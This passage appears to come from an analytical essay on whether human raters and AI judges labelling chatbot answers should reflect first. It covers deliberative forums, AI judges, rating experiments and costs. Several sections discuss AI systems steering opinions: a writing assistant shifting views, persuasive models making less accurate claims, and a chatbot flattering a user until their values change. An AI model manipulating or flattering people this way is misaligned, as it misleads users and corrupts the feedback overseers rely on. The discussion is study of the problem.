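The evidence that argument helps is stronger when a question has a right answer. In 2019, Quanze Chen and colleagues had online workers debate their answers in a live chat. On a task about facts stated in sentences, the average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in earlier systems that showed workers only general justifications.

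Higher agreement is less reassuring when nobody can check the answer. For *DeliChess* (2026), trainees classified messages from group discussions of chess puzzles. Their agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they saw those labels. The paper warns that the 92% reflects how people responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label independently. Café raters might similarly agree because they all deferred to one confident colleague. They should therefore at least record their own choices before reading each other's arguments, and read those arguments without seeing how many people support each answer.

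### Public forums on how AI should behave

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have used deliberative polls to ask the public about AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. They met online, and the control group had 1,108 people. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how support changed for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user:

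| Country | Average before | Average after | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.60 |

In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%. But raw changes like this can mislead. German participants' support fell by 0.91 points, and support in the German control group, which never joined a discussion, fell by about half as much.

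Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control groups were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the discussions changed some opinions. Relative to the control groups, support in Spain for using past conversations rose by 0.99 points when the proposal said users would be told and could delete their history, and support in Germany for relying on sources from the user's own national organizations rose by 1.01 points.

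The people who stayed to the end may have been unusually interested or open to persuasion. Only 39% of those invited to the weekend took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Later forums have also had trouble keeping participants to the end. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 271 of 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey.

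In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their language or location. Both summaries give the direction of people's views but include no before-and-after figures and no example of a product that changed as a result. The lab has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

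Local governments have asked participants for even more time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents each spent at least 25 hours over three weekends considering how the county should use AI. They approved 35 recommendations.

A forum can't deliberate for a weekend over each pair of chatbot answers, but it can help write the rules that raters or AI judges use to choose between them. It might decide, for example, that chatbots should mention serious financial risks even when nobody asks. That rule would favour answer B in the café example and apply to thousands of other conversations.

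### Can an AI judge do the reflecting?

An AI judge can apply such a rule cheaply. It can also read both answers carefully every time, so when a hurried rater misses that answer A never mentions money, the judge may well notice.

A principle that settles a conflict between values is harder to write. Klingefjord and colleagues quote a vague one, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", from a public exercise to write principles for an AI. To apply it, a judge has to decide which qualities count and how much warmth makes up for a missing warning. Those decisions come from the judge's training, which may have included quick human ratings. Longer reasoning by the judge wouldn't remove that influence.

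Asking a language model judge to reconsider may not help in the way it helps people. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that people benefited from revising their answers on its three tasks, while language models tried to revise theirs and failed. These tasks were not about values, and other models or instructions might do better.

Even if an AI judge reasons perfectly, it can only predict what people would say after reflecting, so its judgments aren't evidence of what they actually say. If raters are there to represent the public, the judge also lacks their standing to decide. And it can't report from its own experience whether a message comforted someone whose dog had died.

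Developers could still use AI judges to extend a small amount of human reflection to many more comparisons. Suppose people reflect on 1,000 pairs of responses, and a judge predicts their final choices correctly 90% of the time, while their own quick choices match only 75% of the time. On similar pairs, the judge would predict people's considered choices better than quick labels would. But the developer would need to keep testing the judge against new human choices, especially when the topic or the people changed.

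### Could the AI steer the result?

An AI that guides someone's reflection also influences what they consider. In Blair and colleagues' orchard study, the system's suggestions led five of the 21 participants to rethink what they meant by respect. The researchers see this as evidence that reflective dialogue is valuable, but the interviews would probably be much the same if the AI had talked people into its own idea of respect.

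AI systems can influence opinions without openly arguing. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts moved toward that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Such changes can last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. The AI was helping people correct a mistake, but the result suggests that we can't tell whether someone has learned something or been misled just from the fact that the change lasts. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods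 that made AI systems more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate.

One safeguard is to assign each rater a guide at random. Suppose raters discuss the café answers with one of two AI systems, and 70% of those guided by the first choose B, compared with 50% of those guided by the second. The 20-point difference would come from the choice of guide. Similar results wouldn't prove that neither system steered people, because two systems with similar training may push people in the same direction. The researchers should therefore include a group that reflects without an AI, using a fixed list of questions.

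### Judging an AI by later endorsement

Instead of asking for reflection before a rating, developers could judge an AI by whether people still endorse what it did much later. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of several limits on what an AI may do in pursuit of people's wellbeing. They write it as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, and θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T. D measures how much they would then wish things had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. If the café owner runs out of rent money in the fifth month and wishes the chatbot had warned them, D is high.

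One objection is that the AI can affect θ_T. After a year of flattery, someone may value flattery so much that they approve of everything the chatbot told them. D would then be low because the chatbot had changed the person judging it.

Kanwal and Tran anticipate this and add a limit on influence, which compares a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose someone's concern for candour would stay at 6 out of 10 without the chatbot, but falls to 5, 4, 3 and 2 over four quarters with it. The gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. If the rule allows a total of 5, the chatbot breaks it even if the person is delighted at the end of the year.

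They also want to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula doesn't quite do so. It caps the gap at each moment, so with a cap of 3, a sudden fall from 6 to 4 would be as acceptable as a slow one. To limit speed, it would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares average preferences, so a chatbot that was equally likely to make someone care more or less about candour could appear to have no influence.

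Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their present preferences result from addiction or discrimination. They also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. This rule would block much manipulation but would probably also stop the AI from doing many useful things.

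These quantities are hard to measure, but developers could collect some relevant evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recommend asking for feedback both when people use an answer and after they can see its consequences. Keeping both ratings would at least show whether someone's approval had changed. To estimate how much the chatbot had changed people's values, developers could randomly give some people a less flattering version and compare how the two groups' values changed over the year.

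### An experiment with 400 raters

Suppose a research team recruits 400 raters and randomly assigns 100 to each of four groups. Everyone chooses the better answer in the same ten pairs. Earlier raters were divided over five of these pairs and mostly agreed on the other five. What happens next depends on the group:

- The immediate group is finished for the day.
- The plain re-rating group does unrelated puzzles for five minutes per pair, then chooses again.
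- The private reflection group thinks about each pair for five minutes with both answers on the screen, then chooses again. Nobody has to write down reasons, since that can disrupt judgment.
- The information group also has five minutes per pair, but gets a one-page briefing with relevant facts and the best case for each answer.

Each pair comes in two wordings. In café answer B, for example, the savings would either "cover exactly four months' rent" or "run out after exactly four months". Every rater sees five pairs in each wording, assigned at random, and sees the same wording when choosing again. Two weeks later, all 400 raters rate the ten pairs again, with five switched to the other wording.

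| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| First and second choices in the plain re-rating group | How often answers change without reflection |
| Private reflection and plain re-rating | The effect of being asked to think |
| Information and private reflection | The effect of the briefing |
| Plain re-rating and immediate, after two weeks | Whether choosing twice affects later answers |
| The two wordings, within each group | Whether the framing effect is smaller after reflection |
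| Second choices and choices two weeks later | Whether the changes last |

If 12% of answers changed in the plain re-rating group, 18% after private reflection and 30% after an information briefing, reflection would have added 6 percentage points and the briefing another 12, before any correction for noise. The team should also report how many raters changed their answers in each direction.

An earlier calculation called for about 490 people per group to distinguish rates of 10% and 16%. Here, each group has only 100 people, but each person judges ten pairs. If the tendency to switch on one pair has a correlation of 0.1 with the tendency to switch on another, the 1,000 answers are worth about

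1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 526

independent ones, which is just enough. At a correlation of 0.2, they are worth only about 357, and the team would need more raters. Framing effects are harder to compare. Even if the answers were independent, the gap between the two wordings would have to be about 13 points smaller in one group than in another for the team to detect the difference reliably.

People may also stick to their first choice because they have already made it, as some respondents in the Vietnamese vaccine survey seemed to. To avoid this, the team could skip the first rating in the reflection groups and compare those groups' answers with the immediate group's. But the team would then see only the net change.

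To find out whether the new choices are better, the team could ask accountants to check the pairs where the choice depends on financial questions. As with deliberative polls, it could also check whether the briefing is slanted by giving half of the information group a version written by different experts.

The experiment would take about 433 hours of raters' time if everyone came back and each choice took one minute. At $25 an hour, close to the 25 euros that the French students earned, the raters would be paid about $10,800 in total.

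### The cost of reflecting on everything

For a large dataset, reflection would be much more expensive. Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 pairs. A quick label takes one minute, and reflection adds five. If raters reflect on a share c of the pairs, the average time per pair is

1 + 5c minutes

That is 6 minutes if they reflect on everything, and 1.5 minutes if they reflect on only the most contested tenth.

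| Plan | Hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Quick labels only | 1,667 | $41,667 |
| Quick labels, with reflection on the contested tenth | 2,500 | $62,500 |
| The same, plus a second quick label on every pair | 4,167 | $104,167 |
| Reflection on every pair | 10,000 | $250,000 |

Reflecting on only the contested tenth of pairs costs a quarter as much as reflecting on all of them. The third plan includes a second label because the developer has to find the contested pairs first. Other labelling projects already concentrate effort on contested cases. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), two people classified each comment from a political crisis in Bangladesh. A senior reviewer settled their disagreements and passed the hardest cases to a panel.

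Disagreements do seem to cluster. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used five people per item and found that, after the team had clarified its guidelines, the remaining disagreements were concentrated in particular borderline cases. But two raters may disagree on far more than a tenth of AI answers. If they agree only 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and raters did, they disagree on 37% of pairs. Reflecting on all of those would bring the cost to about $160,000.

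Slow answers may not reliably identify them. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled tweets, and the time between labels was nearly the same whether all three agreed or all three disagreed. A small gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses might be a better signal, and a developer who already had a reward model could calculate it with almost no extra work.

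Neither disagreement nor a small reward gap will reveal mistakes that most raters share. If 90% of raters prefer café answer A at first glance, two raters will both choose it 81% of the time, and the pair will usually look uncontested. The developer should also ask raters to reflect on a random sample of the apparently easy pairs. Checking 2% of the other 90,000 pairs would take 150 hours and cost $3,750. If many raters changed their minds in the same direction, the developer would know to look for similar pairs among the rest.
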